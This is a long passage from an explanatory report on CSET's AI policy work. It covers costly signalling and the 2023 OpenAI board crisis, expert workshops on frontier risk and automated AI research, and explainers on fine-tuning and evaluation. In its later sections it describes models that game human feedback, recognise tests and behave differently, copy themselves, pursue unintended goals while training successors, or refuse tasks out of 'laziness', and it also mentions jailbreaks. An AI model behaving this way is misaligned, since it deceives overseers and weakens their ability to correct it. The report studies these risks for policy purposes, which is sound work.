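The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is also uncertain. OpenAI itself had expected little from ChatGPT, which it called a "research preview", so Anthropic could hardly have known in advance how much it was giving up by not going first. The sacrifice looks large in hindsight because ChatGPT succeeded, but a signal reveals a sender's intentions through what the sender expects to give up, and Anthropic may have expected to give up only a modest amount.

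"Decoding Intentions" also applies different tests to the two companies. It judges OpenAI by how competitors reacted to ChatGPT, a reaction OpenAI had not intended, and Anthropic by what it meant to achieve with its delay. The paper doesn't show that the delay slowed anyone down. Its fairest point about OpenAI is that a careful document could not outweigh the effect of a hugely popular product, which is true whatever anyone's motives were.

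Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude matters less for loss of control than for the race between companies, because an unreleased model still exists and the company's engineers can use it. The delay also did not commit Anthropic to training less capable models. In a pitch to investors that leaked in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

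Patell and Guest describe another limit, which they call the type shift problem. Standard theory assumes that the sender's character stays the same, but the people in charge and their aims change. Patell and Guest had governments in mind, but the problem applies to companies too. Anthropic has since amended its core safety principle as competition grew. Policymakers could not have learned from even a sincere delay in 2022 how the company would behave several years later.

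### From the paper to the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that sold its products. The board had six members that autumn. Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and president Greg Brockman were founders of OpenAI. The independent members were Toner, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND.

The outline of events comes from a New York Times investigation based on more than 25 interviews, which also ran in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

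- October 2023: Altman complained to Toner that her paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's handling of data at the time. Toner answered that the paper was academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI executives that he had reprimanded her.
- November 16: Sutskever and the three independent members voted to fire Altman.
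- November 17: They told him, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.
- November 20: More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- November 21: The two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

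In his email about the paper, Altman wrote, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." He read the paper as criticism from an OpenAI director, although Toner had written it as a CSET researcher. The paper became an example of one of the lessons in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, that "not all signals are intentional".

Accounts differ on what Altman did next. People with knowledge of the conversations told The New York Times that he called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called this "absolutely false" when board members asked her. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar report from The New Yorker, which relied on one source. In May 2024 Toner herself said that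 Altman had lied to other directors to push her out, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

According to Toner, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing Altman when the paper came out, so it was a late addition to a longer list of complaints and not, as some commentators thought, the cause of the firing. The directors had also clashed with him over who should fill three empty board seats, suspected that he was not telling them everything about a chip project in the Middle East, and learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

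One complaint was directly about safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

Toner has denied that a technical breakthrough frightened the board, and no account of the crisis describes a model that had escaped anyone's control. The board members who fired Altman thought they could no longer oversee him, which is a different problem from controlling an AI system. The two problems are connected, though, because a board that gets false reports about safety reviews cannot know whether its company's models are safe.

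Firing Altman put the company and the directors' own positions at risk, which made it about as costly a signal as a board can send, but the board explained so little that outsiders could not interpret it. A lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public. When Microsoft's chief executive asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities. Employees came up with their own explanation, that the board was willing to destroy the company.

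Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity. The directors believed that OpenAI would be stronger without Altman.

### What those involved have said since

Toner and McCauley argued for regulation in an article for The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, but their experience there had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This goes further than the CSET paper, in which Toner and her co-authors had hoped that companies might build trust through costly signals. Toner later took her case for regulation to Congress.

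In her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said she still basically stood behind the big decisions, though confidentiality kept her from explaining all of them. She was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, and she thought this had helped the board act, since a bad reputation in Silicon Valley could not end her career. She still meets people in Washington who know CSET but have never heard of her.

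More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. She described "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause", and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

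Mira Murati, the OpenAI chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). But Murati had also worked to bring Altman back, and said in June that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise (iFeng, 2026, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*). Her testimony is more persuasive because she was not one of the directors who had fired him.

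When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* quotes an earlier remark in which he called the board's failure to keep him out after firing him a governance failure of its own kind. Toner could agree on that point, since the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not use it.

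The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a profit-seeking business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

### The danger the paper is about

The firing gave *Decoding Intentions* a reputation as a paper about AI safety, but its main concern is conflict that neither side intends. The executive summary warns that "the risks of miscalculation and inadvertent escalation will grow" as governments and companies compete. The paper's main recommendation is that policymakers build costly signals into tabletop exercises, which are role-played crises, and into talks with allies and competitors.

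The study discusses safety in two places. Some of the signals are themselves safety work, such as testing models or making them easier to interpret. In the case study on companies, competition leads firms to skip their own reviews, the competition risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019. Neither the executive summary nor CSET's one-page summary mentions AI systems that act against the people operating them.

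The theory is poorly suited to that danger in any case. A costly signal is evidence of the sender's intentions, but loss of control involves a system that departs from its developer's intentions. A company could spend heavily to prove its good faith and still train a model that deceives it. Interpretability research might reveal such a model, but in this framework the research's value as a signal comes from the money spent, not the findings.

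Signals could still help indirectly. If each company could see that the others were taking precautions, none would have to cut corners to keep up. Brundage makes this argument in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He also wants developers to be able to show that both a particular AI system and the organization behind it pose no significant danger to others. Evidence about the system itself would bear on loss of control even if no one doubted the developer's good intentions.

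Observers also have to notice a signal for it to work. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how governments judge their adversaries, found that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid information that takes little effort or risk to send. Similarly, OpenAI's long technical document on GPT-4 reached far fewer people than a chatbot they could try for themselves.

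Daniels applied the theory to Biden's executive order in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on December 15, 2023, less than a month after the OpenAI crisis ended. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes the article as a case for clear signals in AI policymaking. The article's subtitle refers to helping governments "avoid dangerous AI miscalculations", the same danger the October paper described.

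An executive order is a fairly weak way for a government to commit itself. It shows what one president wants, and the next president can cancel it without asking Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order within 15 months, which would have proved wrong any foreign government that took it as proof of lasting American intentions.

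## CSET's expert workshops on frontier risk and automated AI research

Two months before CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, two of its other researchers were named on a workshop report about a similar danger, rival states misreading each other over AI. CSET also held its own expert workshops, and by July 2025 it was examining whether AI companies might hand so much of their research to AI that people could no longer follow it, a concern much closer to loss of control.

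A workshop report records the opinions of people the organizers invited. Readers can learn which views informed people hold and where they disagree. They can't derive a probability from the report, because a different guest list would have produced a different overall view, and they can't treat it as the host's position.

### Confidence-building measures, August 2023

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted the earliest of these workshops. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported the results in August. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations, then split into groups to design measures. Two of the paper's named authors, Margarita Konaev and Andrew Lohn, were at CSET, and the others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft,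 Hugging Face and several research centers. Some participants stayed anonymous. The paper notes that its claims do not represent the views of any employer.

Confidence-building measures became popular during the Cold War. They make a rival's behavior more predictable, as a direct phone line between capitals does, or an invitation to watch a military exercise. The participants chose six for large general-purpose AI models:

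- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
- system cards and similar documents
- watermarks and other ways to trace where content came from
- joint red teaming and tabletop exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues thought rivals could cooperate on safety because a country can share safety research without sharing the research that makes its models more capable. They also acknowledged obstacles. A hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer, and in February 2023 the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Governments might also know too little about their own companies' models to promise anything about them.

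This work barely discusses loss of control. It defines an accident as a malfunction and focuses mostly on how another government will interpret it. Its most detailed case is the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had first identified the plane as military. The commander of a second American ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and kept quiet. This is a good example of passive loss of control, but the work uses it to argue for better communication in a crisis.

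Participants also suggested a database of security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focused on "unusual vulnerabilities and emergent model behaviors". It could include cases of a model acting against its operators, but participants did not specify which behaviors would count as incidents.

### The roundtable with Google DeepMind, July 2023

CSET and Google DeepMind held a virtual roundtable in July 2023 on the most advanced general-purpose models. It was one of nine that DeepMind organized with outside groups that year, according to DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*. CSET published the results in October in *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023).

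*Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, names ten workshop participants. Six came from the hosts, three each from CSET and Google DeepMind, which was building the models under discussion. The others came from Microsoft, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the testing group ARC Evals (later METR) and PNNL.

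Participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems would arrive within a few years. Developers were already giving models tools, longer memory, deeper reasoning, the ability to handle images and sound, and ways to work with other AI systems. Participants then discussed the evaluations companies had begun to run for dangerous capabilities. Several of these capabilities, such as knowledge of weapons or skill in cyberattacks, could help people misuse a model. Others are abilities a model would need to escape control, including copying itself, acquiring resources, deceiving the people who observe it, and understanding that it is being tested.

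CSET's executive summary describes these evaluations as a productive beginning that can at best give early warning of some risks. Bad results could trigger mandatory reporting and extra safety measures. Several participants thought industry carried too much of the responsibility and wanted governments to have enough expertise to check the tests themselves. One idea, modeled on a government process for software flaws, was to reduce the legal liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly. PNNL noted that the comparison is imperfect because engineers do not yet know how to patch an AI model the way they patch software.

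CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* called for policymakers and developers to consider crisis plans for "AI accidents", which was the closest the recommendations came to addressing loss of control. Developers would also agree in advance how to alert the authorities and each other about a dangerous capability. Such plans would help if a model began copying itself, though neither summary describes that emergency. Both summaries state that their themes don't necessarily reflect the views of either host.

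That same summer, CSET ran workshops with CNAS on how to regulate frontier AI. These led to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, in which Toner and Fist judged that no existing proposal was ready to become law and warned that powerful companies might shape new rules to their advantage.

### When AI Builds AI: the July 2025 workshop

CSET held its most substantial workshop in July 2025, a closed-door meeting that lasted a day and a half. AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts attended from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the results in *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026.

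The report has 14 authors, four of whom worked at CSET when they took part. Others came from Microsoft, the Institute for Progress, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the best-known case for slow progress, *AI as Normal Technology*, contributed to the discussion but could not join the writing. Toner and colleagues adapted two of the report's three diagrams from his work.

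The subject was AI R&D automation, the use of AI to speed up or carry out the research that produces better AI. Toner and colleagues use the term for any degree of automation, from a coding assistant to a laboratory that runs without people.

### Why AI research might speed itself up

The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people could design a still smarter one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the modern version, the process can start with a model that makes researchers only a little faster. They then build a better model sooner, and that model speeds them up further.

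By the time of the workshop, companies were already using AI in their own research. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies also used language models to grade other models' answers and filter training data on a massive scale, and their staff often had access to new models before the public did. Toner and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, including a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

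They distinguish two kinds of work. Research engineers write and debug code, run experiments and build datasets, and AI helped most there. Research scientists choose which questions to ask, design experiments and make sense of unexpected results. The forecast depends heavily on whether AI can take over this second kind of work, and on what happens if it can't. The report sets out four possibilities:

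- **Explosion.** AI takes over a growing share of the research, and the gain over human researchers working alone rises from perhaps 20 percent to ten times, then a hundred, then a thousand. People drop out of the process and stop understanding it.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, so abilities level off fairly early.
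- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it cannot do set the pace. People stay closely involved.
- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over one task, further progress turns out to need a new kind of human contribution. Research may go very fast, with people at the center of it.

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 80 percent of AI research instantly, the remaining 20 percent would still take as long as before, so research could go at most five times as fast. An explosion therefore requires AI to take over nearly all of the research, including whatever turns out to be hardest.

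### What could slow it

Toner and colleagues name three likely bottlenecks. AI may continue to struggle with "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, require a lot of background knowledge and lack a clear measure of success. Computing power may run short, since even tireless AI researchers need it to run experiments. And a company may lack data about the outside world.

AI companies can easily record how AI research works, but they know much less about running a factory or discovering a drug. This shortage of outside data affects what happens after AI research is automated. Some participants thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would do well at most other things. Others expected that companies would have to gather data and adapt the system to each new field at considerable cost.

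Two technical questions underlie this disagreement: how few examples a system needs to learn a new task (sample efficiency), and how much a field depends on serial experimentation, in which the result of one trial decides what to try next. Chemists, for example, can't fully predict a reaction by reasoning alone and have to run it, although simulation and automated laboratories may shorten the wait. If AI systems are slow to learn other fields, governments would have some time between the automation of AI companies and its effects on everyone else.

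### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field. The other expected slower progress, ending with systems that still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues doubt that more evidence will reduce this disagreement, because each side can reconcile its view with evidence that seems to favor the other.

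They give an example for each side. AI models in 2025 were clumsy at using a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once the tools got better. The share of research tasks that AI can do has also been growing. Someone who expects an explosion could see this as the start of the feedback loop. A skeptic could reply that companies automate the tasks that are easiest to describe and check first, so rapid progress now only means they will reach the harder tasks sooner and then slow down.

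If AI began to choose research directions well, skeptics who think it never will would find that harder to dismiss and would have to concede a great deal. But Toner and colleagues expect little such evidence until shortly before full automation, when it may be too late to prepare. As a partial solution, they propose ranking research skills from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and measuring how long AI takes to reach each level.

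The two groups agree on policy despite their dispute. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for it now, though they disagreed widely about how likely it is and how it ranks among other dangers. The skeptics at this workshop were therefore willing to prepare in case they were wrong, but others who were not invited might not be.

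### Indicators and transparency

Participants agreed that tracking the trend was still worthwhile, and Toner and colleagues propose three kinds of indicators.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Long tasks, messy tasks, learning new skills on the job | Early warning | Hard to define and only indirectly about AI research |
| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering, running experiments, ideas, strategy | Early and repeatable | Unlike real work, and hard to build for ideas and strategy |
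| Signs inside companies | Spending, hiring, the size of tasks handed to AI, the gap between internal and public models | Shows real use | Late, inconsistent and often secret |

They marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the impressions of researchers at AI companies, and direct measures of research progress, such as how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

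Some of these measures were soon outdated. CORE-Bench, one of the few tests of running experiments that Toner and colleagues could cite, tests whether a model can reproduce published research. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, models scored about 20 percent on it in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. METR, whose measurements of task length were the report's best example of a steady trend, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. Surveys of researchers' impressions have a different problem, which is that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers. METR pointed to its earlier research on this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of an Anthropic risk report.

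Anthropic has begun to test one of the higher skills for which Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark. It compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

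Information about AI R&D automation comes mostly from companies, which publish it voluntarily and unevenly. Some details would help competitors, and companies may favor figures that attract investors. Toner and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 did little to reveal the indicators they wanted. They offer two options:

1. Companies could disclose key indicators, by choice or by law, with sensitive details going to the government and a more general account to the public. Washington could use its existing partnerships with CAISI or, if needed, the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rule.
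2. Lawmakers could protect whistleblowers at frontier companies. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, and an alarming experiment may break no law.

Attendees disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory. Some with government experience said that companies were already willing to share information informally and that strict rules might put lawyers in charge of what gets shared. Outsiders cannot easily check how well these informal channels work, which is a reason to treat that assurance cautiously.

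### Human control and what the report recommends about it

The report's executive summary warns that fully automated research could lead to "impaired ability for humans to understand and control AI". The body begins its explanation with a paper by Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which describes how automation can increase risk by reducing people's ability to understand and control the research and by shortening the time they have to react.

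Toner and colleagues explain each route. Researchers already have trouble fully understanding what AI systems produce. As AI did more of the work, it would leave fewer records that people could read, and competition would leave less time to read them. Developers might dislike this but automate anyway because their rivals would. Several attendees also raised the possibility that systems could have goals their makers did not intend. With fewer people watching, such a system could use the research process to serve those goals, for instance while helping to train its successor. Toner and colleagues call this more speculative. Even without it, their account explains more of how people could lose control than any other CSET work discussed so far, and it treats competition as a cause of that loss instead of a reason to go faster.

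The recommendations are weaker than the diagnosis. Transparency gets the most space because it interested participants most. Most of the proposed indicators would show the public how much research AI does, but not whether people can still correct it. One indicator, how often people review AI's work or intervene in it, comes close to measuring control, but Toner and colleagues list it as a sign of how useful AI has become.

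Toner and colleagues call for better risk management when companies use their own frontier models for research, a recommendation that matters largely because AI systems may not always obey. They also ask policymakers to consider rules for this internal use, which the EU's AI Act might not cover outside Europe. Toner returned to the subject after the July 2026 break-ins. Toner and colleagues do not say what the rules should require. Clymer and colleagues had been more specific, asking developers to secure critical software against theft by people and AI systems, and to report catastrophic risks rapidly to their home governments.

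Other options are standard national security measures. US intelligence agencies could find out what foreign companies are doing, and export controls could slow America's competitors if computing power decides who can automate research fastest. Export controls are the only option in the report that would clearly slow anyone down. The report also mentions "break-glass plans" for sudden leaps in capability but does not describe one. It acknowledges that the workshop did not settle on strong recommendations and that further work is needed to find measures sufficient for the extreme scenarios.

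### What companies have disclosed since

In September 2026 Anthropic published much of the kind of information that Toner and colleagues had asked for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The best-known figure is that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

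IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. No measured task was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

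The figure is Claude's assessment of its own work, and a share of tasks is a poor measure of speed. In August Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both camps at CSET's workshop could cite these numbers. A skeptic would note that AI takes part in nearly everything and the pace has not doubled, as Amdahl's law would predict, while someone expecting explosive progress would point to the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

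Anthropic also measured oversight, which was not on CSET's list. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion actions, or at least 20,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most serious. These numbers are directly relevant to control, but they leave out whatever went undetected, which is the concern in loss of control.

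METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check, for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to read it. CSET had predicted both the secrecy and the ambiguity. METR's experience suggests that even full access would not have ended the argument, though the redactions leave the public less able to judge than METR.

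### The lab employees' letter on pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

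The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted the option of more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

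The letter's request goes further than CSET's, because the signatories wanted the means to act on what Toner and colleagues wanted governments to see, which was how far automation had gone. The two requests are complementary, since nobody can pace research without measuring it. The CSET report treats foreign countries mainly as competitors to slow down or watch, while the letter treats them as partners.

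The letter is also the kind of evidence CSET's authors wanted, since it reports the impressions of people who work on these systems. It is stronger evidence than an anecdote from a closed workshop, although the signatories chose themselves and the letter gives no probability or date. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence of what the companies would do. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, supporting a tool that does not exist yet is a low-cost signal, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which no lab could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

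In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asked the labs to keep to the framework until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities. Ten days after the employees' letter, TIME had quoted Toner in an article on the race to automate AI research, and CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) directed readers from that article to the workshop report.

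## CSET's technical explainers on evaluation, steering outputs and agents

CSET's staff had more control over the content of their explainers than over that of workshop reports, which depends on who attended. The explainers are short guides for officials on how language models work, how developers steer them and how to test them. They are good evidence of what CSET thinks officials must understand, but readers can infer little from them about what it wants done, because a writer can explain a technique without recommending it and may leave out a danger only because it seems too technical for beginners. The writers still chose the examples, most of which involve a chatbot that misleads its user or a user who wants to do harm.

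### How developers shape a model

In pre-training, the first stage of building a large language model, developers feed the model enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web, and it learns to predict which word or part of a word is likely to come next. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a CSET primer by Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), compares the result to an "improv machine", which is good at continuing patterns but cannot check whether what it produces is true. Lohn had done paid testing of models for Meta and OpenAI, and was working at the National Security Council by the time the primer came out.

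CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, the second part of a series completed in March 2024, shows how predicting text differs from answering questions with an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. If a user asked the pre-trained version for the capital of France, it might reply "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam.

Developers fix this with fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. The method is expensive because people usually have to write or select the examples. The model also copies people's mistakes, and the standard version gives developers no way to show it what to avoid.

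Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with a score. That is easy in the board game Go, where a program can tell who won, but nobody can write code that measures whether an answer is helpful and harmless. Developers therefore train a model to estimate it, using human feedback:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, following the developer's instructions.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can then score any answer.
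3. They train the original model to give answers that score higher.

The model is thus two steps removed from what its developer wants. It learns to raise a score that only estimates what the human raters would prefer, and the raters can be wrong.

Some developers use AI for part of the rating. In CSET's description of Constitutional AI, Anthropic first trains a model to be helpful even when a request is harmful. It then gives the model harmful requests, has it criticize and rewrite its own answers, and fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. In the last stage, a language model replaces the human raters and ranks answers according to written instructions.

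Developers can also intervene before or after this training. Before it, they can remove harmful text from the pre-training data. In one study that Ji and colleagues cite, this filtering made a model less likely to produce harmful text but worse on standard tests. After training, developers can screen the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model.

### Why training guarantees nothing

CSET writes that developers use these techniques "because they seem to work", not because anyone has principled reasons to expect them to work. Testers can find some of the situations in which a model misbehaves, but not all, and both the model and the reward model may act unexpectedly in situations unlike those in their training. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. After an update in late 2023, ChatGPT seemed to become "lazier" and more often refused to finish long tasks.

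Fine-tuning also leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only makes the model unlikely to use them. Users can bring them out with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering. Anyone who can fine-tune the model again may undo its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Safeguards can also block too much. Ji and colleagues call current methods "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", because a model trained to avoid violence may refuse to describe the plot of an R-rated film.

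The most serious weakness is in the human feedback. People find it hard to judge a summary of a very long document, and CSET warns that as models produce more complex work, training for approval could lead to outputs that "merely seem good to human raters". Such a model would have learned to appear correct, much like the robot in Arnold and Toner's 2021 paper that tricked its human monitor. A loss of control could plausibly start this way, because the people correcting the model would no longer notice its mistakes. CSET gives the problem one sentence, then turns to AI feedback as a possible improvement, while warning that researchers are relying on "increasingly complex and circular mechanisms".

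Ji and colleagues similarly warn that a badly designed feedback process may teach a model to seek approval instead of giving users what they want. They cite a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a capable system pursues a goal its developers did not intend even though they specified the right one. The primer mentions that users might get answers they don't like, but it doesn't explain that the paper is about AI systems with the wrong goals.

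### Testing a model and testing its use

Researchers cannot predict which abilities a model will gain from training, so they have to test it. CSET's *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, published in 2024, describes several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so it is cheap to run and useful for comparing models. Other methods include red teaming and, for some dangers, custom experiments such as METR's tests of whether a model can copy itself onto a new server. No model at the time could carry out every step, so METR's researchers did some of the harder ones by hand to see how the models handled the rest.

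In 2025, CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* divided tests into those that examine a model by itself and those that examine what happens when people use it.

| | Model safety evaluation | Contextual safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model capable? | Is the model useful? |
| Methods | Capability tests, benchmarks | Red teaming, uplift studies |
| Example | Whether a chatbot answers biology questions correctly | Whether people plan better with a chatbot than without one |
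| Weakness | Good answers may not matter in real use | Results depend on the testers' skill, mood and teamwork |

The distinction matters because a model can pass the first kind of test and make no difference in the second. A chatbot may know dangerous facts that anyone could find with a search engine. In a RAND study of planning for biological attacks, the participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. Both kinds of test also measure proxies, such as knowledge or planning time, because nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack. Evaluators then have to judge how well these proxies indicate the real danger.

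CSET mostly treats context as a person using a model. Its questions for contextual tests cover what a user can do, whether an adversary can break through the safeguards, and whether a malicious actor becomes more likely to succeed. An AI agent that disables its own monitoring doesn't fit these questions well, although CSET's definition also covers effects on "other connected systems". CSET adapted the 2025 explainer largely from the 2024 one. The later version is clearer about method but says less about control, leaving out METR's self-copying tests and the warning that models might recognize a test.

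### The limits that have become sharper

In 2024 CSET listed seven problems with evaluation. Models quickly reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks, and many abilities have no adequate test. Developers train models to do well on well-known tests, which makes the scores less meaningful. The field lacks common standards, so rewording a prompt can change the result. Test questions leak into training data, and abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. A model might learn to tell a test from real use. Nobody knows how well test results predict what happens outside the laboratory. A Stanford study funded by CSET found that a model can do well on some measures of reliability and still be unreliable in other ways, which suggests why this last problem is hard.

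In 2024, the worry was that future models might recognize when they were being tested. CSET compared the possible result to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggested that developers might even encourage it if regulators relied on the scores. By 2025, models' ability to recognize tests was affecting research. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, a review by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an attempt to train two OpenAI models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims. Signs of covert behavior fell by a factor of about 30, but part of the drop may have come from the models realizing that they were being tested.

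The problem has since grown. Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its own models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts, a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

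CSET had in mind a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, but a model may also behave worse when it believes nothing around it is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic model often reasoned that the people it was attacking in a cyber test were simulated, when in the original incident they were real. They advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

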